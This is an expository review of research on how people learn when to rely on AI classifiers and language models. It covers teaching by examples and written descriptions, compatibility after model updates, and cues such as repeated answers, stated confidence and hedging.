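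*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) studied how errors affect people's reliance on AI that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five, but which diagrams had failed made no significant difference.

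An average bid can't show whether people learned the pattern. Someone who knew that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid low for those and high for complex ones, and still average the same as someone who had only counted the errors. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future studies should vary how easy the pattern is to learn.

### What experienced players knew about their assistant

Marvin's workers saw immediately what each decision had earned or cost them, and they had nothing else to learn. People usually have to learn about a classifier while doing a difficult task of their own. In the online game *Stall Catchers*, volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of mouse brains and deciding whether a blood vessel is flowing or stalled. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, gave 58 players a simulated assistant that was right on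 75% of clips. It made the same number of errors for every group, but the kind of error differed.

Players judged 40 clips with the assistant and learned the right answer after each, then judged another 40 without feedback. Afterwards, 72% said they did not know, or were unsure whether they knew, what types of errors the assistant made. When asked which vessels it got wrong more often, 62% thought its errors were evenly split.

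| Assistant | Errors on 20 flowing vessels | Errors on 20 stalled vessels | Players who thought the errors were evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 12 of 19 |
| Tends to answer "flowing" | 1 | 9 | 11 of 17 |
| Tends to answer "stalled" | 9 | 1 | 10 of 16 |

Players in all three groups were about equally likely to say that errors were evenly split between the vessels, although this was true in only one group. Those who were right may just have assumed an even split. In the two groups with an uneven split, only 9 of 33 players knew which vessels caused more errors.

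The rule was short because the assistant's own answer was the cue. An assistant that tended to answer "flowing" was wrong 9 of the 28 times it did so (32%), but only 1 of the 12 times it answered "stalled" (8%). Either answer could be right or wrong, as with the version of Marvin that workers could not learn to handle, and each player saw only ten errors with feedback.

Average accuracy still rose from 66% without the assistant to 73% with it. Players accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations from the assistant that tended to answer "stalled", compared with about half from the one that tended to answer "flowing". They were already better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could tell that many of the false "stalled" answers were wrong. As in the Mars experiments, people can reject bad advice without knowing when to expect it.

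Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* were more confident. They said that continued use had taught them where their image software often goes wrong, and that they rechecked those findings more carefully. Nobody tested what they had learned. They may well be right, since they have more experience and know the task better than most Stall Catchers players, but many of the cruise-control owners had also been sure of things that were false.

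### Teaching with chosen examples

If ordinary use leaves people unsure when to rely on a classifier, a teacher could show them a few cases where it succeeds or fails. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, chose such cases using a model of how people generalise. In the model, a person starts with a rule of thumb, such as leaving a question to the AI when unsure of the answer. Each example teaches the person to rely on the AI or on themselves in all sufficiently similar cases. If lessons conflict, the most similar examples count for more. In cases unlike any example, the person goes back to the rule of thumb.

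A program uses this model to select the examples:

1. For each case in a collection with known answers, it calculates whether the person or the AI is likely to do better.
2. It tries each case as a possible example, together with different limits on how far the person might extend the lesson.
3. It predicts how many mistakes the person and the AI would then make on the whole collection, and keeps the example and limit that reduce this number most.
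4. It repeats the search, taking the lessons already chosen into account, until it has enough examples.

In the strict version, the program considers only limits within which the same choice is best for every case. Mozannar and colleagues proved that this version achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best set of examples would bring. Suppose the rule of thumb leads to 30 mistakes in 100 cases and the best set would cut this to 10. The program's set would cut it to at most about 17. The proof assumes that people learn as the model describes.

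Mozannar and colleagues had online workers answer questions about Wikipedia passages with the help of a simulated AI. The questions covered 11 topics, such as music, politics and soccer, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 people studied nine examples, each from a different topic. For each example, they answered the question, saw the right answer and the AI's, and then saw two more examples that marked the edges of the region around the first, with a list of words typical of that region. They then wrote down the lesson in their own words, and their notes stayed on the screen during a 15-question test.

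Of the 50 participants, 25 correctly identified where the AI was good or bad. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a comparison group of 50, which studied examples chosen by an older method called LIME, only 14 identified the AI's strengths or weaknesses correctly. Unlike the first group, they saw no examples from the edges of a region and no lists of typical words, so better selection of examples may not fully explain the difference.

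Half is a low share for a boundary that involved one feature and no randomness. The feature seems to have been hard to recognise. Workers in Marvin's game could see at once that an object was small, round and red, but the participants here had to work out from a few passages that "musicians" was the category that mattered.

Teaching did not raise the average score, which gave partial credit for partly correct answers. The average was 58% both with teaching and in a third group that had none, though the third group had an advantage during the test because it could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Among the people who were taught, those who had written accurate lessons scored 63%, compared with 54% for those who had not. But people who are good at finding the lesson may also be good at answering the questions, so the lesson may not explain all of that gap.

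Even people with accurate lessons often failed to follow them. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so handing it questions at random would give a score of about 47% on those questions. People with accurate lessons scored 53% on the questions they handed over, with a margin of error of about 7 points, and 74% on the questions they answered themselves.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated learners that behaved as the model assumes. In one image task, four examples raised their accuracy from 91% to 96%. In another simulation, most of the benefit disappeared when the program had no information about which cases the learner would get wrong and the learner also generalised imprecisely. In the experiment with real people, the program had no information about their abilities or rules of thumb. The method might do better with professionals whose past decisions are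 on record.

### Teaching with short descriptions

Half of the learners in Mozannar and colleagues' study did not describe the region correctly, so an obvious alternative is to give people the description. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tried this with 225 online workers in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Each worker labelled 30 items in one of three tasks: telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, naming the type of landscape in a satellite image, or naming the species of a bird. Some worked alone, some with a simulated AI, and some with the AI and short descriptions of its weaknesses.

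The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak group and one of five in another. In the review task, the weak groups were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. When an item from a weak group came up, workers with descriptions saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", so they did not have to remember the description or recognise that it applied. Recognising that a description applies can be the hardest step, as *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found when people had to match questions to descriptions of a language model's failures.

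The table shows overall accuracy. The AI alone scored 73%.

| Task | Working alone | With the AI and descriptions | Clearly better than with the AI but no descriptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 56% | About 14 points higher | No |
| Satellite images | About 90% | No clear change | No |
| Birds | Below 73% | About 8 points higher, and above 73% | Only for woodpeckers |

Cabrera and colleagues conclude that describing where an AI fails can significantly improve accuracy. But in the review and bird tasks, the significant overall difference was between people who had the AI with descriptions and people who had no AI, and part of that gain came from the AI. The best evidence for the descriptions comes from the woodpeckers, which people labelled well alone, badly with the AI's advice, and well again when they also saw the description.

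In the hotel-review task, people left much of the information in the descriptions unused. There are only two possible answers, so when the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer in both weak groups would get 26 of 30 right, or 87%. People given descriptions averaged about 70%, and the descriptions did not significantly improve their accuracy in either weak group. Perhaps they took "20% accurate" as a reason to judge the reviews themselves, which they did barely better than chance. Telling them to choose the opposite answer might have worked better.

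They improved mainly on ordinary reviews, where they followed the AI more. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that once people can assign an AI's errors to particular groups, they find it more dependable elsewhere. The excuse in the camouflaged soldier experiments also increased reliance, but here people relied more on the AI for items it got right 95% of the time. Their trust ratings did not change.

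### A head start, faster learning or a lasting gain

Descriptions could give people a head start, speed up their learning, or leave them with a lasting advantage. Cabrera and colleagues tracked accuracy from the first item to the last and found that the pattern differed by task.

With satellite images, people who had descriptions started ahead of those working alone, but their lead faded as the others learned the categories, and the two groups finished at about the same level. With birds, people who had descriptions started ahead of those who had only the AI and stayed ahead for 30 items. Both groups improved at a similar rate, so there was no sign that the descriptions sped up learning.

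Only the results for the reviews suggest that descriptions sped up learning. People with and without descriptions began at about the same level, and those with descriptions improved by 0.6 percentage points per item, or about 18 points over the task. However, Cabrera and colleagues tested only whether each group improved, and did not compare how fast the groups improved. With about 25 people per group, the difference in speed could be due to chance.

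None of the tasks shows whether the descriptions left people with lasting knowledge, because the descriptions appeared whenever they were relevant until the end. Testing this would require removing them for the last ten items or bringing people back a week later. One person who never saw a description noticed that the AI usually got the general kind of bird right but the exact species wrong. That rule covers both wrens and woodpeckers, and it might have helped this person more than either description would have when judging a new pair of similar birds.

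### Wrong, incomplete and outdated descriptions

The more people rely on a description, the more an error in it will reduce their accuracy. Suppose a developer improves the review classifier so that it is right on 95% of reviews with many exclamation marks, but leaves the old "20% accurate" description in place. A person who had learned to reverse the AI's answers on these reviews would now be right on 5% of them. Over 30 reviews, that person would get about 22 right, while someone who always followed the AI would get almost 26.

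There is little direct evidence on the effects of wrong descriptions. In a study of 136 participants, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025, *Imperfections of XAI*) found that imperfect explanations affect how people rely on an AI and how well they perform with it. However, those explanations covered single answers, not where the AI fails. Beggiato and Krems's drivers gradually stopped believing in cruise-control problems that the experimenters had invented, so people can unlearn a false description if they keep using the system in the situations the description covers. Someone who overrides the AI every time in those situations may never check whether the description is true. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a dishonest teacher could fabricate the AI's answers and make people rely on the AI whenever the teacher wanted.

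An incomplete description can also mislead people, because they may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the AI is reliable. Cabrera and colleagues' participants relied on the AI more when no description appeared, which was correct because the experimenters had described every group on which the AI performed poorly. Real developers won't know all of these groups. If the AI also failed on reviews that mention children, people who had learned to trust it outside the described groups would accept more of those errors than people who had never seen a description.

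Updating a classifier can make even a complete and accurate description of its failures wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. If the old version made 50 errors in 1,000 cases, all on younger patients, she caught them because she checked those predictions carefully. The new version makes only 20 errors, but she misses them all because she still trusts its predictions for elderly patients.

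In one test, the accuracy of an automated system called Marvin rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. For one group of workers, the updated Marvin failed only on objects it had failed on before. For example, it had failed on all blue squares and now failed only on small ones. These workers earned more after the update. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right, and these workers did worse than people whose Marvin had never improved. They had to relearn when Marvin would fail, and each mistake cost them 16 cents.

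Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

If Marvin improves from 80 right answers in 100 to 85 without any new errors, its compatibility score is 80/80, or 100%. If all 15 remaining errors are on cases it used to get right, the score is 65/80, or 81%. Bansal and colleagues also tested real classifiers that predicted reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. Retraining them on 5,000 examples instead of 200 made them more accurate overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Most updates are less drastic, so they may preserve more of what users have learned.

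A developer can reduce the disruption by changing what the program minimises during training:

total loss = usual loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A higher λ penalises new errors more heavily. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably.

Developers can also tell users what has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people take longer to correct their mental models when they don't know how an update has altered the system. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it perform worse, and another in which just telling users there had been an update helped restore their trust after failures. Such a notice may lead people to trust the new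 version more without showing them where it fails.

People may also keep expecting a failure that no longer occurs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that users change their beliefs too little after both successes and failures. Someone who has seen a language model invent a fact may still distrust it after many correct answers.

Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new descriptions with each update so that users don't have to discover the changes by making mistakes. Their experiment did not include an update, but Marvin's game would be a good way to test the idea. Halfway through the game, one group could read "Marvin now fails on large red circles", while another would have to learn this from mistakes that cost 16 cents each.

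## Teaching people where language models fail

In Cabrera and colleagues' study, workers used an AI that did one task at a time, and the experimenters knew every kind of item on which it failed. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, does thousands of tasks, and even its developer doesn't have a full list of its weaknesses.

### Why use teaches so little

People may use the same chatbot to plan a meal, repair a spreadsheet formula and read the total off a photographed bill. They treat success at one task as much stronger evidence of ability at the others than it is. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not, and that their understanding of its strengths and weaknesses stayed incomplete.

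Errors are also rare enough to miss. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash got about one in 22 questions about recent news wrong, and GPT-5 about one in seven. A person who asks ten such questions has a 63% chance of getting no wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash and a 21% chance with GPT-5. People may overlook the errors they do get, since they usually ask questions they don't know the answer to.

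For *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), researchers asked five models 142 factual questions, once in full and once without a detail needed to tell what the question was about. The models either asked for clarification or answered as if nothing were missing, and the wording of a guess did not show that it was a guess.

Some users also stop exploring. *MonitrLLM* (2026) compared transcripts of ordinary use with people's own reports of how it went. Conversations with follow-up prompts failed 2.5 times as often as those with a single exchange. One frustrated participant went back to "simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well". That is sensible, but this person, like a pilot who avoids a confusing mode, stops learning where the system fails.

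What users learn about a model's failures can become outdated when the model changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on sets of four similar questions. A model passed a set only if it answered all four correctly every time. On picture tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 31% of the sets and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 62%. On reasoning and language tasks, the two versions scored 82% and 83%. A user who had learned not to trust the older version with pictures would have to revise that rule after the update, but not the rules about reasoning. Before the final test, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the researchers had used to develop the questions, and redirected requests to a newer model.

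### Catching errors and predicting them

Users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) thought ChatGPT often made mistakes on highly specific or technical topics. Most felt they could usually recognise its errors, especially in subjects they knew.

Experiments are less encouraging. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people answered questions with help from a language model called Theta. They got 67% right when Theta's answer was correct and 25% when it was wrong, yet they rated their confidence slightly higher when it was wrong (5.10, compared with 4.82). *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of support for people answering law-school admission questions with an AI. With the best of these, a written explanation of the AI's answer, people agreed with 89%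 of the correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of the wrong ones.

These figures measure how often people caught errors when they could see the answer, not whether they could predict them. Participants in such experiments have had little chance to learn where the AI fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had one session, with a median of 30 trials and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

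### From groups of errors to lessons

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a procedure that finds an AI's weaknesses and teaches them to users. It follows up the experiment with Wikipedia passages, in which only half the learners could put the lesson into words. This time, a program writes the lesson for them. There are four steps:

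1. **Find the groups.** Researchers first record how people do the task alone and when they choose to use the AI. A program turns each item into a list of numbers, so that similar items lie close together, and searches for neighbourhoods in which people would do better by changing their habits.
2. **Describe them.** A language model receives 15 examples from inside a group and five from outside, and writes a description. The program then looks for outside items that fit the description well and inside items that fit it badly, and the language model revises its text.
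3. **Teach them.** For each group, the user judges an example and learns whether the AI was right. The user then sees the description, advice to use or ignore the AI, its accuracy in that group and more examples.
4. **Test the users.** People who had the lessons work on new items with the AI, and researchers compare their accuracy with that of people who did not.

In one task, people decided whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects with the help of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

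| Correct answers | Road images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and advice on each item, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the road images by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more correct image in 20, but made no difference on the exam questions.

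The gain on road images may have come more from practice than from the descriptions. Another group, which practised with feedback on examples chosen by an older method but saw no descriptions, scored 80.4%. That is too close to the 82.6% scored with descriptions to show which kind of lesson worked better. The descriptions were also vague. One covered streets and highways "with typical traffic conditions and without severe weather conditions", which fits much ordinary driving.

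Berger and colleagues' re-analysis also suggests that feedback helps. In studies that gave both explanations and feedback, people working with AI outperformed whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. In studies that gave explanations without feedback, they fell short of that benchmark by 0.31. However, the first effect could plausibly be zero, and none of the studies varied the feedback itself.

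The lessons may not have helped with the exam questions because everyone, including the people without lessons, saw a card that listed GPT-3.5's accuracy in various subjects, such as 86% in psychology and sociology and 44% in moral scenarios. The experiment therefore tested whether lessons add anything to a short briefing. Mozannar and colleagues suggest another possible reason. GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included a statement that the question had no clear answer, which warned everybody.

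The possible benefit was also small. Suppose a third of the questions come from subjects in which GPT-3.5 is right 44% of the time and a person working alone would be right 53% of the time. Someone who ignores the AI on exactly these questions, instead of following it, gains nine points on a third of the test, or three points overall. The margin of error for the difference between the groups was almost five points, so the experiment could have missed the benefit even if everyone had applied the lessons perfectly.

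### Which failures are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues looked for the cause in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They checked whether GPT-3.5 had failure patterns worth teaching, whether programs could find them, and whether people's accuracy when using the AI was the right way to judge the teaching.

A useful pattern accounts for many of a model's errors without taking in too many of its correct answers. The researchers measure these two qualities separately:

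coverage = errors in the group ÷ all of the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

Suppose a model answers 1,000 maths problems and gets 100 wrong. The table shows three descriptions that a user could learn.

| The model often fails on | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 80 | 520 | 80% | 0.15 |
| Linear equations | 20 | 40 | 20% | 0.50 |
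| Linear equations with fractions on both sides | 4 | 1 | 4% | 4.00 |

A user who avoids the model for all word problems escapes most of its errors but gives up 520 correct answers. The description of equations with fractions is very reliable but rarely matters. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least a third of the time. Even at that ratio, a user who stops asking about linear equations loses two correct answers for every error avoided, so the rule helps only if the user has a better way to solve them. The researchers accept that the threshold should depend on the stakes. In medicine, an error in one answer out of four may justify a warning.

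By this standard, GPT-3.5 had many failures that people could be taught to expect. All five maths subjects in the exam collection qualified, as did two health subjects that accounted for 37% of its errors on health questions.

Programs were worse at finding these groups. The researchers scored how closely each method's descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged more than 3.25. For abstract algebra, it produced a phrase about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would fit most of mathematics. Asking GPT-4o what a list of the wrong answers had in common worked better in five of seven comparisons, with averages of up to 4.47. The score doesn't measure whether a method's other descriptions were true.

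Poor descriptions probably aren't the whole explanation, because Stringham and colleagues taught the same descriptions as Mozannar and colleagues in their own user test and found a benefit.

### Predicting failures after a lesson

The difference was in what they measured. A person who rightly distrusts the AI's answer can still get the question wrong, so Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people only whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions (yes, no or uncertain). The same people judged the same questions again after the lessons.

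Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. The average score rose by nearly one standard deviation (an effect size of 0.88), which is usually considered a large effect. Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 points, compared with 11 for the others.

No group took the test twice without lessons, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after a pilot with online workers produced mostly unusable answers. People who are less motivated or find the instructions harder might learn less.

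A bigger doubt is that much of the improvement may have come from learning when the test called for the answer "uncertain". Recognising that no rule applies is useful, but it is different from predicting an error. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the expected answer to these was "uncertain". Nobody scored on them before the lessons, when there were no descriptions to compare them with. Afterwards, the average score on them was 63%. That change alone adds about 16 points to the average for the whole test, while the two groups of participants gained 11 and 20 points in total.

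The results by subject give a better idea of what people learned about GPT-3.5.

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Predictions improved in ten subjects in the full table, nearly all of which the descriptions named. They got worse in subjects that the descriptions seemed to cover but did not name. The lessons had taught people that GPT-3.5 does well on sociology, and many apparently took questions about moral scenarios to be sociology. People predicted failure on 16 of these questions before the lessons and on three afterwards. The card in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment listed GPT-3.5's accuracy on moral scenarios as 44%, so the lessons had increased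 people's trust in the model on one of its weakest subjects.

People seem to have made the opposite mistake with statistics and machine learning, applying a warning about quantitative questions and predicting failure where the test counted success as the right answer. For machine learning, the warning may not have been a bad guide, because GPT-3.5 got only 43% of those questions right in the earlier experiment. That low score may, however, reflect the few questions that happened to be on the test.

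A true description can therefore still mislead people about cases near its boundary. "Good at sociology" needs a note that it doesn't cover moral scenarios, or an example from just outside the group, like those that marked the edges of a region in the experiment with Wikipedia passages.

### What is left to teach about stronger models

GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, and better models leave fewer patterns of this kind. Among 4,900 school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five groups worth teaching for GPT-3.5, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, and one for GPT-4o, which accounted for 11.2%. They left out one type of problem with an accuracy of zero, so there may have been slightly more to teach. One rule is easier to remember than five, but a user who followed it perfectly would get no warning of almost 89% of GPT-4o's errors.

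GPT-4o is now an old model, but Kelly and colleagues show what kinds of simple mistakes the models of late 2026 still make. Their 544 questions form 136 sets of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. At least three of four people had solved each original, and at least one earlier model had failed each question.

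Each model answered every question six times. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. From the six tries, the researchers calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times in a row. That rate averaged 85.8% for the same five models.

Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The most common mistakes involved positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and counting objects (23%). As a failure pattern, questions with pictures are easy to recognize and have high coverage, but their error ratio is low. On the original questions, the models averaged 83% on vision tasks, which gives an error ratio of about 0.2, well below Stringham and colleagues' threshold. The 73% also does not describe errors in everyday use, because the researchers had selected questions that made models fail,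 and 58% of those included a picture.

A user who stopped using a model for pictures would give up about five correct answers for every error avoided. It makes more sense to ask the model anyway and check the counts and positions by eye. People are good at counting objects and judging their positions, so they can correct the model once they know where to look.

A narrower rule would be hard to learn from experience. Among the 12 best models, in between 61% and 85% of the sets with any failure, the model made errors on only one of the four questions and got the other three right every time. Someone who has seen a model miscount mugs can't conclude that it will miscount the mugs in the next picture. The errors aren't random either, since in one set 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Something about that question must make it difficult, but it isn't something a person would notice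 and turn into a rule.

Other features are easier to see. When a model failed a question, the mistake involved a partly hidden object, such as one key in a bunch, 16% of the time. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved a familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one given, or had accepted a false premise. A user could watch for overlapping objects and altered puzzles, but nobody has measured how often models get such questions right.

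### Difficulty, repetition and stated confidence

People may also predict whether a model will fail by how hard the question seems to them. That can work if the AI is like a person in the relevant way. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people who thought that AI makes similar decisions to humans predicted its choices with errors about 8% smaller. But for simple tasks, a person's sense of difficulty is misleading. Across 19 types of question, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. The models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

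Experts may be better at judging where a model will fail when the work is in their own field. *SciPredict* (2026) tested language models on predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments. The models were more often right on questions that human experts had rated as easier or more feasible to predict, and the experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an expert may be able to rank questions of one kind by difficulty even if human difficulty is a poor guide to whether a model is better at counting or at logic.

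Users can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Participants who worked with Theta were less confident when its answers were inconsistent. The table, calculated from Kelly and colleagues' results, shows what would happen if a user asked each question four times.

| Model | Right all four times | Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Wrong all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
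| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |

With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, disagreement among its repeated answers would expose most of the questions it can get wrong. When GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable, gets a question wrong at all, it usually gets it wrong every time. Its wrong answers may still differ, which would also alert the user, but if it makes the same mistake four times, the repetition will make the user more confident. This cue therefore loses much of its value as models improve.

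The user can also ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they could not.

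Overconfidence alone need not be a serious problem, since most of Li and Steyvers's participants learned to allow for it within 50 trials. It matters more whether a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies that measured this with a score called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Models score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, so confidence is a real cue. But to cut errors from 25% to 5% by discarding doubtful answers, a model would also have to discard more than half of its correct ones.

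A language model's uncertainty helps users only if they can see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people were better at judging which answers were right when the wording of the model's explanations matched its confidence.

Current models differ greatly in how often they express doubt. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged on correct answers, so it is unclear whether hedging is a cue to failure. Suppose a model gets 70 of 1,000 questions wrong and hedges on 39% of those. If it also hedges on 39% of its correct answers, hedging does not help the user spot errors. If it hedges on only 5% of its correct answers, about 37% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. The user would then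 have good reason to check every hedged answer, but 43 of the 70 errors would still come without a sign of doubt.
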